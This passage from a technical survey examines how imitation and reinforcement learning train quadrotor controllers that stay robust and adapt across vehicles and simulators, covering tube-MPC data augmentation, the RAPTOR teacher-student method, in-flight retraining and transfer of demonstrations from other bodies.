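The drag test is closer to a change of dynamics, and there the tube method's advantage was that it needed fewer demonstrations. Every method eventually succeeded in nearly all flights, and DAgger became as accurate as the tube method. Under the strong force, plain behaviour cloning failed completely. Sampling only a small region near the flown path was not enough either, so the samples have to reach as far as the disturbances will push the aircraft.

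The original experiment gave similar results for sparse sampling, which used one demonstration while DAgger with random forces used ten. Their cost gaps were almost equal, at 3.8% and 4.1%. Dense sampling did much worse in that experiment, with gaps of 10% and 26%, but matched sparse sampling in the later version. Training took 114 seconds with dense sampling, compared with 3.8 seconds for sparse sampling and 10.8 seconds for DAgger with random forces.

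The method is more useful when demonstrations are hard to collect, as they are on a real aircraft, than when it only saves seven seconds of computing. Tagliabue and How recorded the expert flying one circle on real hardware, trained a network on that recording, and then flew the network with a drag board and a hanging load that were not part of its training. When networks were trained on randomly sampled paths, the method needed less than half as many demonstrations as the alternatives to follow new paths of the same kinds.

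They also compared networks on 27-second real flights with combinations of a 250 g hanging load, wind of up to 10 m/s and a drag surface. One network had learned from a single simulated demonstration with tube samples, and the other from 10 or 20 demonstrations with random forces. The average horizontal distance from the expert's flights was 3.5 to 9 cm for both, and neither was consistently closer.

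A robust expert can be inaccurate. With the load attached, the expert's average height error on the figure of eight rose from 11 cm to 42 cm, and a network that copied it perfectly would make the same error. The expert also loses accuracy by keeping its distance from limits. On a circle close to the position limits, in calm air, its horizontal error was 27 cm, compared with 15 cm for an ordinary predictive controller. But the ordinary controller broke the limits when it flew with both load and wind.

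### A flip learned from two demonstrations

Near hover, one gain $K$ works for the whole flight. In a flip the aircraft turns upside down, so Tagliabue and How used a nonlinear expert that solves a harder optimisation problem at each step. Labelling 25 extra states exactly would mean solving that problem 25 more times. Instead, they replaced $K$ with a matrix, computed once per step, that describes how the best command changes with the state. Computing it took about a third as long as a full solution. The error of a label produced this way grows with the square of the labelled state's distance from the flown state.

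The policy trained on approximate labels completed the flip, but inaccurately. After one demonstration with sparse samples, every simulated flight succeeded, with and without wind, but the cost gap in calm air was 747%. Training then continued without the augmented data, using only new demonstrations with exact labels. After ten demonstrations in total, the gap was 29% and training had taken about two minutes. DAgger with random forces still had a gap of 91% after 200 demonstrations and 33 minutes.

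On the real aircraft, a network trained on two demonstrations completed all five flips, turning at up to 11 rad/s. It also completed all three attempts with a hanging load and all three with a drag surface, but for these Tagliabue and How had to raise the gains of the attitude controller below the network. Their disturbance bound covered forces on the aircraft but not changes in how it rotates, which the attitude controller had to handle.

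### Why the tube does not cover a missing tilt

A tube built on a point mass would have to treat attitude lag as a disturbance. If the expert reverses its command from 3 m/s² in one direction to 3 m/s² in the other, the quadrotor is at first still accelerating in the old direction, so its acceleration differs from the command by 6 m/s². No controller limited to 3 m/s² can reject a disturbance that large. For comparison, Tagliabue and How used a bound of 35% of the weight, or 3.4 m/s², which they describe as the safe limit of their aircraft.

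They avoided the problem by including tilt in the expert's model, with a first-order lag like the one Kamel and colleagues measured. The disturbance then had to cover only drag, wind, loads and the error of the linear model. The method can widen the range of data around a reasonable model, but it cannot turn point-mass data into quadrotor data.

The data augmentation would also need changes for flocking, because each extra sample is an isolated state and the flocking networks use sums that are up to three steps old. A displaced vehicle would need a matching history, and producing one means simulating how the vehicle got there. Tagliabue and How (2022) solved a related problem for cameras in *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning*. They used a three-dimensional model of the surroundings in the augmentation and, in simulation, learned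 a camera-based policy from one demonstration.

### Optimal trajectories with unmodelled torques

At Delft University of Technology, Ferede and colleagues computed demonstrations for one accurate model, which included drag and a motor lag of 60 ms. From each of 100,000 random starting states, a solver found the trajectory to hover that minimised energy use, measured as the integral of the squared motor commands. The starting states included positions up to 5 m to either side, tilts of up to 40 degrees and any allowed rotor speed. Each trajectory takes about eight seconds on one processor, so the whole set takes about 220 processor-hours, or just under an hour on their 256-processor server.

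A network with three hidden layers of 120 neurons then learned to output the four motor commands directly. This is behaviour cloning, and the network never flies the quadrotor during training. The varied starting states replace the DAgger or added noise used elsewhere, consistent with the theorem that widely spread expert data keeps errors from compounding.

In simulation, the network flew ten laps of a 3 m by 4 m rectangle from hover to hover without overshooting. On the real aircraft, a Parrot Bebop, the paths were more spread out. On the forward leg, the aircraft lost too much height, sped up and overshot the next corner. Ferede and colleagues compared the measured and modeled torques and found a slowly varying pitch torque that the model lacked. It mostly pushed the nose down, which would explain the loss of height.

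They had no formula for this torque, so they changed the data. They added a constant external torque to the model and computed another 100,000 optimal trajectories, each with a randomly drawn torque of up to 0.04 N m in roll and pitch and 0.01 N m in yaw. At the upper limit, an uncorrected pitch torque would tilt this aircraft by about 9 degrees in a tenth of a second. The network received the three torque values as additional inputs. In flight, the aircraft estimates them by subtracting the torque that the model predicts from the torque that the gyroscope implies,

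$$M_{\text{ext}} = J\dot\omega + \omega \times J\omega - M_{\text{model}} .$$

The gyroscope signal needs smoothing, which delays the estimate, so the method can correct only errors that change slowly.

In the same flight test, the sideways drift disappeared and the overshoot shrank considerably. Energy use improved more than arrival time, but both remained clearly worse than in simulation. Ferede and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to other unmodelled effects.

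They also flew a version trained to pass through waypoints without stopping, for which 10,000 trajectories were enough. They compared it with a conventional controller that followed smooth precomputed paths, which they sped up until it crashed. Over four laps, the network used less energy than any of the conventional flights, but the fastest of those finished well ahead of it. The energy result is unsurprising because only the network was trained to minimize energy use. The test with a weight attached to one side of the aircraft is more informative. The network slowed down but still finished sooner than every conventional flight, and it kept control while a motor stayed at its limit. The conventional controller crashed at a lower speed than before. They appear to have flown each setting only once.

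The Delft work on such networks goes back at least to *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019). There the network commanded thrust and pitch acceleration in a vertical plane, and conventional controllers handled the rest. *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) switches from minimizing energy to minimizing time, and its network takes the next two waypoints into account.

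### One command for different vehicles

Ferede and colleagues drew random torques and gave each one to the network as an input. Domain randomisation usually leaves the drawn values out of the input, so regression drives the network towards the average of the commands that the different vehicles need, just as it averages over flock situations that look alike.

To hover, a 1.0 kg aircraft needs 9.8 N of thrust and a 1.6 kg aircraft needs 15.7 N. A network trained on masses across this range that cannot tell them apart learns to output about 12.8 N at the target height, which is right only for 1.3 kg. If it also learns to reduce thrust by 13 N for each metre above the target, the lightest aircraft settles 23 cm too high and the heaviest 23 cm too low. More data would not help, because the network already fits the average.

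Two recent studies varied the training parameters, kept the learning method the same and tested the results on real Crazyflie drones. Both used reinforcement learning. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy*, measured the average horizontal error on a figure of eight with a top speed of 1.6 m/s. With all parameters calibrated and no randomisation, it was 2.8 cm. They then changed one parameter at a time, with these errors in centimetres:

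| Parameter | Randomised by ±10% | Randomised by ±30% | Set 30% too high | Set 30% too high, then randomised by ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.1 | 6.6 | failed | failed |
| Inertia | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor time constant | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Randomising a calibrated parameter always made tracking worse. Randomisation helped greatly when the thrust coefficient was wrong, but it did not make up for a wrong mass, even though the range should have included the true value. The small differences may not be reliable, since Chen, Yu and colleagues flew only one trained policy per setting. For instance, randomising around a wrong thrust coefficient oddly gave a smaller error than randomising around the right one.

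Gräfe and colleagues randomised several parameters together. The full range was ±10% for mass and ±20% for inertia, motor behaviour and thrust, and they also shifted the centre of mass and tilted the attitude measurement. The average hover error was 28.5 cm without randomisation, 10.0 cm at half the full range, 4.3 cm at the full range and 7.1 cm at one and a half times the full range. The drone's standard controller had an error of 2.8 cm.

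These results disagree about whether to randomise, but differences between the studies explain most of the disagreement. Gräfe and colleagues found mainly vertical errors. They suspect small discrepancies in mass and thrust, which no lower-level controller corrected. Chen, Yu and colleagues had calibrated those values and measured only horizontal error. Both studies suggest measuring mass and thrust first and randomising what remains uncertain. Gräfe and colleagues also suggest that adding a constant offset to the motor commands might work instead.

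For an imitation policy, the effect also depends on whether the expert's commands change with the vehicle. The flocking formula gives the same acceleration whatever the lag, so if the lag were randomised, each state of the flock would still have only one label. However, the relation between the old sums and the flock's present state would vary with the lag. The network would learn an average over the lags, which should suit the AirSim quadrotors better than a lag of zero if the range of lags is sensible.

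### What memory and parameter inputs change

The conflict disappears if the network can distinguish between the vehicles. Zhao, Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation*, did this for a simulated six-rotor aircraft. They varied 13 quantities, including mass, inertia, drag, arm length and external forces and torques. Whenever one changed, they recomputed the expert's model, gain and tube so that every label suited the current aircraft.

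In the first stage of training, the policy learns from the expert and receives the aircraft's true parameters, which a small network compresses into eight numbers. These parameters would not be available on a real aircraft, so in the second stage another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last 400 states and actions, which span 0.8 seconds. This works because the same command moves a heavy aircraft less than a light one, and the record contains both the command and the resulting motion.

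Zhao and colleagues tested the result with parameters drawn mostly from ranges twice as wide as in training. The average position errors, over 30 variations of the test conditions, were:

| Controller | Heart-shaped path | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows the true parameters | 5.8 cm | 10.4 cm |
| Robust controller that estimates disturbances in flight | 12.5 cm | 16.3 cm |
| Network without adaptation | 27.8 cm | 32.2 cm |
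| Network with adaptation | 11.0 cm | 17.5 cm |

Adaptation removed roughly half the error. The adaptive network did about as well as the estimating controller and computed each command 24 times faster. Under a steady side force of 6 N, larger than any in training, its error settled below 10 cm, compared with 50 cm for the network without adaptation. These results all come from simulation, whereas the simpler torque estimate of Ferede and colleagues worked on a real aircraft.

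Memory can therefore help or hurt, depending on the data. The $K=4$ flocking network received a short history but trained on only one kind of dynamics, so nothing in its training showed that the same history could mean something else on another vehicle. Its input also lacked the vehicles' commands, which it would need to infer the lag. A different remedy is to train a separate expert for each vehicle and distil them into one network, but that network also needs some way to recognise the vehicle.

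### Mixing and fine-tuning across simulators

Combining point-mass and AirSim flights in one dataset would bring back the averaging problem. Networks with several exchanges would receive similar histories from both simulators that require different commands. With ten times as many point-mass samples, the average would lie about 91% of the way from the AirSim command to the point-mass command. Giving the AirSim samples ten times the weight would move the average to the midpoint, which is still wrong for both simulators.

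Fine-tuning avoids this by finishing on the accurate data alone. For the flip, rough labels gave the network a good start, and a few exact demonstrations then corrected it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they used tube samples only with the first demonstration and plain DAgger afterwards. Of the versions they compared, this one reached the lowest tracking error in the shortest time. In both cases, however, the simulator stayed the same and only the labelling changed.

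A network updated only on new data may forget whatever those data do not repeat. Tagliabue and How updated each network on only the newest batch of demonstrations for the flip, and plain behaviour cloning never learned the manoeuvre. They suspect that forgetting was one cause and too little variety in the data was another.

Nobody appears to have tried fine-tuning on the flocking task. The $K=4$ network could train on retuned point masses and then continue with DAgger in AirSim, with a fraction of the flights needed to train there from the start. The expert's formula is the same in both simulators, so the network would mostly have to relearn how old data relate to the current state. If that is what degraded performance, a small number of AirSim flights should recover most of it.

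## Controllers that adapt to quadrotors they have not seen

The adaptive network of Zhao and colleagues identified the aircraft it was flying from a record of recent commands and motion, but only in simulation. Other networks that use such a record have since flown real quadrotors that differ widely in size and power.

### Inferring the vehicle from its response

Suppose a network has to hold its height on quadrotors whose maximum thrust is anywhere from 1.5 to 5 times their weight. To hover, they need between 67% and 20% of their maximum thrust. Before the network has seen any motion, training with squared error leads it to command the average, about 34%. A quadrotor with a ratio of 5 then accelerates upwards at 7.1 m/s². Ignoring motor lag, it gains $\Delta v = 0.35$ m/s in $\Delta t = 50$ ms, which is enough to work out its ratio $r$:

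$$r = \frac{1 + \Delta v/(g\,\Delta t)}{f} = \frac{1 + 0.72}{0.344} = 5,$$

where $f$ is the commanded share of maximum thrust. In that time the aircraft has risen less than a centimetre.

A recurrent network can do something similar. It carries a few numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates them with each measurement. Nobody gives it the formula. It learns whatever summary of the past reduces its copying error. If $h_t$ stands for all observations and commands so far, and $\Xi$ for the vehicle's parameters, the regression drives it towards

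$$\pi(h_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\,[\,\pi^*_{\Xi}(s_t) \mid h_t\,],$$

where $\pi^*_{\Xi}$ is the expert for that vehicle and $s_t$ the true state. A network without memory also outputs an average, but here the average covers only the vehicles that would have responded as this one did. The network doesn't need every parameter either. Doubling both mass and thrust leaves the motion unchanged, so it only has to find ratios such as thrust to weight and torque to inertia.

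Measurement errors distort the estimated ratio. In the example, a velocity error of 5 cm/s shifts it by 0.3 over 50 ms, and by 1.5 over a single step of 10 ms. If the velocity arrives 20 ms late, the aircraft seems to have gained only 0.21 m/s, and the ratio is estimated as 4.2. The next hover command would then be 24% of maximum thrust instead of 20%, which would accelerate the aircraft upwards at 2 m/s².

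### A thousand teachers and one student

In *RAPTOR*, Jonas Eschmann, Dario Albani and Giuseppe Loianno trained one small network to control the motors of almost any ordinary quadrotor. They began with reinforcement learning on a single recurrent network, which showed no sign of converging. They then divided the work:

1. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with masses from 20 g to 5 kg and maximum thrusts of 1.5 to 5 times the weight. Arm length and inertia followed from these with some random variation, so a light aircraft also had short arms.
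2. They trained a teacher for each quadrotor by reinforcement learning. A teacher flew only its own quadrotor and received the full simulated state, including motor speeds and any outside force.
3. For ten rounds, the teachers flew ten flights on each quadrotor, and the student learned to copy their commands.
4. For another 990 rounds, the student flew all the quadrotors itself. At every state it reached, the teacher for that quadrotor supplied the correct command.
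5. After each round they discarded the flights and collected new ones.

The last two steps are close to DAgger, but the teachers never take over after the tenth round, and the dataset does not keep flights from earlier rounds. Keeping every flight would have needed too much memory, and the researchers found that training only on fresh flights was faster and gave better policies.

The student receives position, attitude, velocity, body rates and its own previous command, but none of the vehicle's parameters. It has 2,084 weights and a hidden state of 16 numbers, and uses less than a tenth of the available computing power even on the smallest aircraft. Training took 31 minutes per teacher on one processor core, about 34 hours for all the teachers on a single laptop, and another 1.9 hours for the student. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that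 pairs one policy with an explicit disturbance estimator, criticises this approach as computationally intensive and complex. The approach is complex, but a day and a half of training on a laptop is not much computing.

Eschmann and colleagues sampled the size of each quadrotor uniformly and scaled its mass with the cube of its size. About half of their quadrotors therefore weigh less than 1 kg, compared with only a fifth if they had sampled mass uniformly.

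A controller that uses memory to infer its vehicle's dynamics can be misled by the motion of a target it is following. Such a controller usually receives its position and velocity relative to the target. If the target's velocity jumps, the relative velocity jumps too, and the network infers that its vehicle has impossibly strong motors. The researchers therefore made the target follow smooth random paths in half of the training flights. A flocking network with this kind of memory would have the same problem, because it measures velocity only relative to its neighbours, so any neighbour's acceleration would look like its own.

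### Flying unseen quadrotors

The first tests used seven simulated quadrotors that were not among the 1,000. The student eventually flew all seven well, though a large model and the default quadrotor in the Flightmare simulator needed the most training. The tests measured how long each aircraft stayed within set limits, because rewards are not comparable between agile and sluggish vehicles.

Eschmann and colleagues also varied the number of teachers. Even with few teachers, the student stabilised the test vehicles from difficult starting states without crashing. They kept all 1,000 because the teachers have to be trained only once. The experiment measured flight duration, which is a poor indicator of precision, so it does not show how many teachers an accurate controller needs. That number matters for other robots, whose teachers may take far longer than half an hour to train.

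To test whether the hidden state contains information about the vehicle, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio from the state's 16 numbers. On new flights of the 1,000 training quadrotors, the formula explained 95% of the variance, with a typical error of about 0.2. The network had not been explicitly trained to estimate this ratio.

They then flew the same network, without retraining, on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, the heaviest carrying water bottles. The aircraft had different motors, propellers and flight software. On a figure of eight, the average error was 11 cm with a ten-second lap and 20 cm with a 5.5-second lap. On a Crazyflie, the error on the faster path was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy that the same group had trained for that drone alone. If only horizontal error counts, the general policy's error was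 4 cm larger.

Some tests went outside the training distribution:

- One aircraft had a flexible frame, although every simulated frame was rigid.
- Another flew with up to three of its two-blade propellers replaced by three-blade ones. In training, all four propellers were always identical.
- The researchers switched the network on in mid-air, with an empty memory, on an aircraft moving at 4.5 m/s, and it brought the aircraft to a hover.
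- In Flightmare, the simulated quadrotor had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, far above the training limit of 5. It stayed stable, but with a large height error. When the researchers capped the ratio at 5, tracking was excellent.

The network also flew until the battery was empty, although each training flight lasted only five seconds.

Delay caused the clearest failure. Some aircraft took their velocity straight from a motion-capture system, without combining it with onboard acceleration measurements, and these aircraft slowly oscillated up and down. The researchers reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 ms. They believe the network relies too heavily on velocity to identify its vehicle, which fits the calculation above. Adding a short-term velocity estimate from the accelerometer greatly reduced the problem. Conventional controllers tolerate delays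 of this size, so the network's memory probably made the aircraft more sensitive to them.

### Imitation together with reinforcement learning

*A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues, 2024) placed the adaptation lower in the control cascade. A conventional controller sets total thrust and body rates, and the network converts them into motor speeds 500 times a second.

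Training had two phases. In the first, the policy received the simulated aircraft's true parameters, compressed into eight numbers, much as in the work of Zhao and colleagues. It learned partly by copying a conventional controller that also knew the true parameters, and partly from a reward for following commands smoothly and staying in the air. The training objective was

$$(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{reward}} - \alpha\,L_{\text{imitation}}, \qquad \alpha = e^{-0.001\,n},$$

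where $n$ counts training epochs. Copying dominates at the start, the two parts have equal weight after about 700 epochs, and the reward dominates from then on. In the second phase, another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last 100 states and commands, which span 0.2 seconds.

The training vehicles weighed between 0.23 and 0.95 kg and had arms 4.6 to 20 cm long. Their motor constants, the thrust per squared motor speed, varied by a factor of about 200. In a simulated test on 100 random quadrotors weighing up to 1.8 kg, the learned controller kept every aircraft within 2 m of its path. A controller tuned for the average vehicle did so for 22% of them, and the best conventional adaptive controller for 77%. The learned controller's average position error was 15 cm, compared with 6 cm for the expert that knew the parameters.

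Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues then widened the range of vehicles to as much as 16 times that of the training set. Success stayed near 100% and fell to 95% only at the widest setting. The physical meaning of "16 times" is unclear, because the paper's scaling formulas, taken literally, would give 1.4 m arms and a mass above 200 kg at one end of the range and a negative arm length at the other. The actual sampling presumably differed, so the figure is better read as a rough measure of difficulty than as a range of sizes.

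They repeated this test with parts of the method removed. With imitation alone or reinforcement learning alone, success fell to around 60% as the mismatch grew. Imitation alone gave the smallest tracking errors but slightly fewer successes than reinforcement learning alone. They hypothesize that imitation reduces the error at each instant, whereas reinforcement learning also rewards staying in the air, so a policy may accept a larger error to avoid a crash.

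The ablation is weak evidence against imitation because the imitation-only version lacked more than the reward. It used DAgger without the separate networks or the two training phases, so it had no module trained to estimate the vehicle's properties. Without one, a network tends to learn a compromise between vehicles, which alone would be expected to lower its success rate. A fair test would remove only the reward and keep the whole architecture. The student in *RAPTOR* comes close to such a test, since it learned only by copying its teachers and still adapted. But the teachers had learned from rewards, including one for survival, so reinforcement learning still contributed through the labels they provided.

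The two studies also disagree about whether to keep command levels separate. Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues tried replacing both the conventional controller and their own with one network. Its success rate at the widest setting was 28%, and they concluded that the levels should stay separate. The RAPTOR student combines the levels in one network and covers a wider range of masses than Zhang and colleagues' training set. Separate levels are therefore not essential, though they may make training easier when there is only one expert formula to copy.

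On real aircraft of 267 g and 985 g, the learned controller was less accurate in calm conditions than a conventional one tuned to each aircraft. Its errors on a circle were 3.3 and 5.7 cm, compared with 1.7 and 4.6 cm for the conventional controller. With a weight of up to 20% of the aircraft's mass hung off-centre, the learned controller's errors were 13 and 17 cm, compared with 26 and 40 cm. When one motor of the larger aircraft lost 20% of its thrust, the conventional controller failed completely, while the learned one kept flying with an average error of 57 cm. These results come from three flights per setting.

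The extreme-adaptation controller did much worse in a later re-test. In *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vaidya and Keshavan (2025) compared it with their own controller in simulation, on four paths and four arm lengths. Its errors were about 15 to 45 cm, and theirs about 1 to 3 cm, even when they sampled vehicles by the earlier paper's rules. In most of these tests, it also did worse than a predictive controller with the wrong parameters.

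Part of this difference probably has little to do with adaptation. Vaidya and Keshavan's network and predictive controllers all receive the next second of the path. The extreme-adaptation network only follows thrust and rate commands from a separate controller, and that controller determines much of the position error. The re-test does show that staying within 2 m of a path is a lenient standard, since a controller can meet it on every vehicle and still be too inaccurate to fly through a narrow gap.

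Reinforcement learning can also train a policy with memory. Vaidya and Keshavan trained their policy this way and used supervised learning only for the module that estimates the vehicle. *MAVEN* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, with a network that summarises recent flight. On a real quadrotor, its single policy adapted to a mass increase of up to 67% and to the loss of thrust on one rotor. Imitation mainly makes training easier, because each teacher has to learn to control only one vehicle.

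### Updating the policy during flight

All these networks keep their weights fixed in flight, and only the hidden state or the estimate of the vehicle changes. Another approach retrains the policy during flight.

*Learning on the Fly* first trains a policy for 15 seconds on a simple simulated quadrotor that tilts but has no drag and reaches any commanded body rate instantly. In flight, a workstation records the last few seconds of motion. Every three seconds, a small network learns the difference between the measured acceleration and the simple model's prediction. Every five seconds, the policy retrains for about 1.5 seconds in the corrected simulator. It learns by following gradients through the simulator, so it needs no expert to imitate.

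The researchers tested this in a detailed simulator with a constant disturbance of 2 m/s² along each axis. One of the controllers they compared, DATT, combines a learned policy with fixed weights and a separate disturbance estimator, and was trained on disturbances up to half that size. The table gives average position errors in centimetres.

| Controller | Hover, calm | Hover, disturbed | Figure of eight, calm | Figure of eight, disturbed |
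|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple policy, never updated | 12.8 | 123 | 31 | 136 |
| Predictive controller with disturbance estimate | 9.1 | 55 | 10.9 | 28 |
| DATT | 1.3 | 23 | 7.8 | crash |
| Policy updated in flight | 1.5 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 13.7 |

Most of the improvement came within three or four updates, or 15 to 20 seconds of flight. DATT was more accurate on a circular path in calm conditions, with an error of 5.8 cm against 16.7 cm, but it took about two hours to train. The updated policy's advantage is largest when the disturbance is outside the range the fixed policy was trained on.

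When the researchers started from a detailed model with drag and rotor effects instead of the simple one, training took twice as long and the final error was about the same. The correction learned from flight data apparently made up for most of what the simple model left out, at least in hover.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, used a similar loop to make a quadrotor fly faster. Their correction covers body rates as well as acceleration, and each simulated flight starts from a state the real quadrotor has just visited, so errors in the model have little time to build up. Each adaptation step takes about nine seconds. A separate rule speeds up the path when the predicted tracking error is below a threshold and slows it down otherwise. In about 100 seconds of flight, the peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s.

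A single update sharply reduced the tracking error after hardware changes that included clipped propellers and a payload of 31% of the aircraft's mass. In a simulated wind of 5 m/s, one update cut the error from about 24 cm to 6 cm. The full method reached a top speed of 6.8 m/s in that wind, compared with 4.7 m/s for a version without the learned correction. At high speed, correcting both acceleration and rotation was more accurate than correcting acceleration alone.

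Retraining takes seconds, which is too slow to rescue an aircraft that the initial policy cannot keep in the air, and it has to start again whenever conditions change. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (Xing, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines retraining with memory. A recurrent network summarises recent flight for both the learned correction and the policy. When a previously encountered wind returned, a real quadrotor recovered in about one second, compared with five for *Learning on the Fly*. In simulation under the strong disturbance, the error fell to 3.6 cm in hover and 6.4 cm on the figure of eight. With a cut propeller, which the system had not encountered before, the real aircraft still needed two rounds of retraining to reduce the error from 52 cm to 24 cm, and more rounds to reach 12 cm.

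The in-flight methods have so far relied on motion capture and a powerful external computer. Xing and colleagues warn that noisier onboard measurements could cause the system to treat sensor errors as new dynamics. Updating an imitation policy this way would also require an expert that can use the corrected model, such as a predictive controller, and the flocking formula contains no dynamics model to correct.

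### The same equations with different numbers

The vehicles in these studies obey the same equations and differ mainly in the constants. RAPTOR's training set contains only flat, symmetric quadrotors with four identical motors. The controller can tolerate small departures from this design, such as mixed propellers or a flexible frame, but larger ones are harder. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) tests simulated quadrotors whose rotors sit at irregular positions. A general policy succeeded in 58% of trials, and in 80% when it also received a description of the body. Policies trained for a single vehicle succeeded in 97%.

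A point mass differs from a quadrotor more than any of these do, because no choice of constants in its equations makes it tilt. A network with memory, trained on point masses that deliver different fractions of the commanded acceleration, would learn to treat a weak response as low thrust, since nothing else in its training causes one. A quadrotor's response is weak at first because the aircraft is still tilting. The network would raise its command, and the aircraft would accelerate too much once it had tilted. The vertical oscillations that Eschmann and colleagues saw with delayed velocities are probably a mild form of this.

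In-flight correction has a similar limitation. The methods above work because their simple models already include tilt. If the simulator modeled only position and velocity, a correction computed from those and the current command could not represent attitude lag, because the same position, velocity and command can occur at different tilts, depending on earlier commands.

For a vehicle that takes acceleration commands, a parameter, the attitude lag $T_a$, can represent part of this structural difference. Training on values of $T_a$ from zero to about 0.5 s would cover both the point mass and the measured quadrotors, and a network with memory of past commands and accelerations could estimate which value applies. Nobody appears to have tried this with an imitation-trained policy, which would also need an expert whose commands account for the lag.

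## Imitation across different kinds of robot

Demonstrations can also come from a body that shares no equations of motion with the learning robot, such as a person's hand or a wheeled robot. Researchers usually handle the difference by choosing an action that both bodies can carry out, such as reaching a waypoint or moving the gripper along a path. The policy learns only that action, and each robot's own controller computes the forces, much as the GLAS quadrotors tracked a virtual point mass. The approach works only if the learning robot can follow the path.

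### From a hand-held gripper to a flying arm

The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) is a hand-held gripper with a camera on it. A person does a task with it, and the recordings are used to train a policy that outputs the gripper's path and opening width. No robot is involved in the recording, so the data contain nothing about any robot's limits. In *UMI-on-Air*, Gupta, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested such policies on an aerial manipulator, a flying robot with an arm.

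In simulation, Gupta and colleagues trained one policy per task on human demonstrations, then ran the policies on four simulated bodies. The tasks were to take a can out of a cabinet, push a 1 cm peg into a 2 cm hole, turn a valve, and put a can in a bowl. They show the success rates in a chart and give numbers only for the average gains from their own correction method, presumably in percentage points.

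| Body | Controller that follows the path | Success with the plain policy | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flying gripper | follows perfectly | upper reference | none needed |
| UR10e, a fixed arm with six joints | joint angles with a speed limit | close to the reference | small, mainly on hard tasks |
| Aerial manipulator | model predictive control | clearly lower | over 9% |
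| Aerial manipulator with position noise | the same | lowest | over 20% |

The noise simulates the average error of about 3 cm measured on the real aircraft while it hovered near a target. This error is larger than the hole, and only the aircraft failed the peg task. In the cabinet task, the fixed arm slowed down near the limits of its reach, but the aircraft overshot and hit things.

The correction uses a property of the policy, which is a diffusion policy. It starts from a random path and removes the noise in several steps until a plausible path remains. People do a task in different ways, so different starting noise can lead to different plausible paths. At each step, Gupta and colleagues let the robot's controller predict how far it would stray from the current path, add up the squared errors into a tracking cost $L_{\text{track}}$, and shift the path in the direction that lowers this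 cost:

$$\tilde a^k = a^k - \lambda\,\bar\omega_k\,\nabla L_{\text{track}}(a^k).$$

Here $a^k$ is the path with $k$ denoising steps to go, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, and $\bar\omega_k$ grows as the noise disappears. Suppose a path moves 3 cm per step but the arm can move only 2 cm. After ten steps the arm is 10 cm behind, and the squared errors add up to 385 cm². The gradient pulls each point of the path towards where the arm can be at that time, and the next denoising step pulls the path back towards a motion a person might have made.

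The policy needs no retraining for a new robot, because only the controller in the cost changes. Given the same camera image, the correction moved the fixed arm's path up, away from awkward joint positions, and the aircraft's path down. Performance collapsed under the noise when $\lambda=0$. A very large $\lambda$ also hurt performance, because the tracking cost contains no information about the task, and a path that is easy to follow may still fail at the task.

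On the real aircraft, the corrected policy put a 2 cm peg into a 4 cm hole in all five attempts, while the plain policy dropped the peg or ran out of time. The corrected policy also picked the right lemon in four of five trials and screwed in a light bulb in three of three. At a location with no recorded demonstrations, it succeeded in four of five attempts with a 5 cm hole.

This is good evidence that feedback from the controller helps, but it provides little evidence about attitude lag. The aircraft's six rotors are arranged so that it can push in any direction without tilting, which makes it more like a point mass than a quadrotor is. Its losses came from noise, momentum and limited force. A quadrotor would probably lose more, though the same correction could account for tilt if the controller's model included it.

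The correction also helps only when tracking limits the robot's performance. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several policies on simulated arms absent from the training data. UMI succeeded in 21.1% of episodes and UMI-on-Air in 21.4%. Giving UMI three camera views instead of one raised its success rate to 57.9%, so nearly half of its failures must have come from having only one view.

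Fan and colleagues' policy receives a description of the arm's joints and predicts joint movements together with the hand's path. It reached 63.0%, only about five points more than UMI with the same number of views. On a real Franka, a common research arm, their policy completed 14 of 20 trials and three-view UMI completed 11. On a real OpenYAM, whose reach is shorter than that of nearly 99% of the training arms, their policy completed 13 and UMI completed none. Predicting only the hand's path was nearly enough on a typical arm but failed in every trial on an extreme one, though the test included only one such arm.

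### Quadcopters flown on ground robots' data

The first tests on aircraft used navigation policies. In *GNM*, Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) trained a network on recordings from ground robots with top speeds from 0.2 to 10 m/s. The network takes a goal image and the robot's recent camera images and outputs five waypoints, which a separate controller on each robot follows.

They divided every waypoint by the robot's top speed. In a quarter of a second, a robot at 0.5 m/s covers 12.5 cm and one at 10 m/s covers 2.5 m, but after the division both waypoints are 0.25. Without the division, similar images would have labels that differ by a factor of 20, and regression would average them. In moderately difficult indoor courses, a wheeled robot missing from the training data completed on average 95% of the way to the goal with scaled waypoints, 54% with velocity commands and 26% with unscaled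 waypoints.

A policy trained on four datasets from only three kinds of robot, all wheeled, scored 0.99 on a DJI Tello, a small commercial quadcopter. A policy trained only on one wheeled robot's off-road recordings scored 0.79 on the Tello, while one trained on another robot's office recordings scored 0.21. The scenery in the data therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the robot's body.

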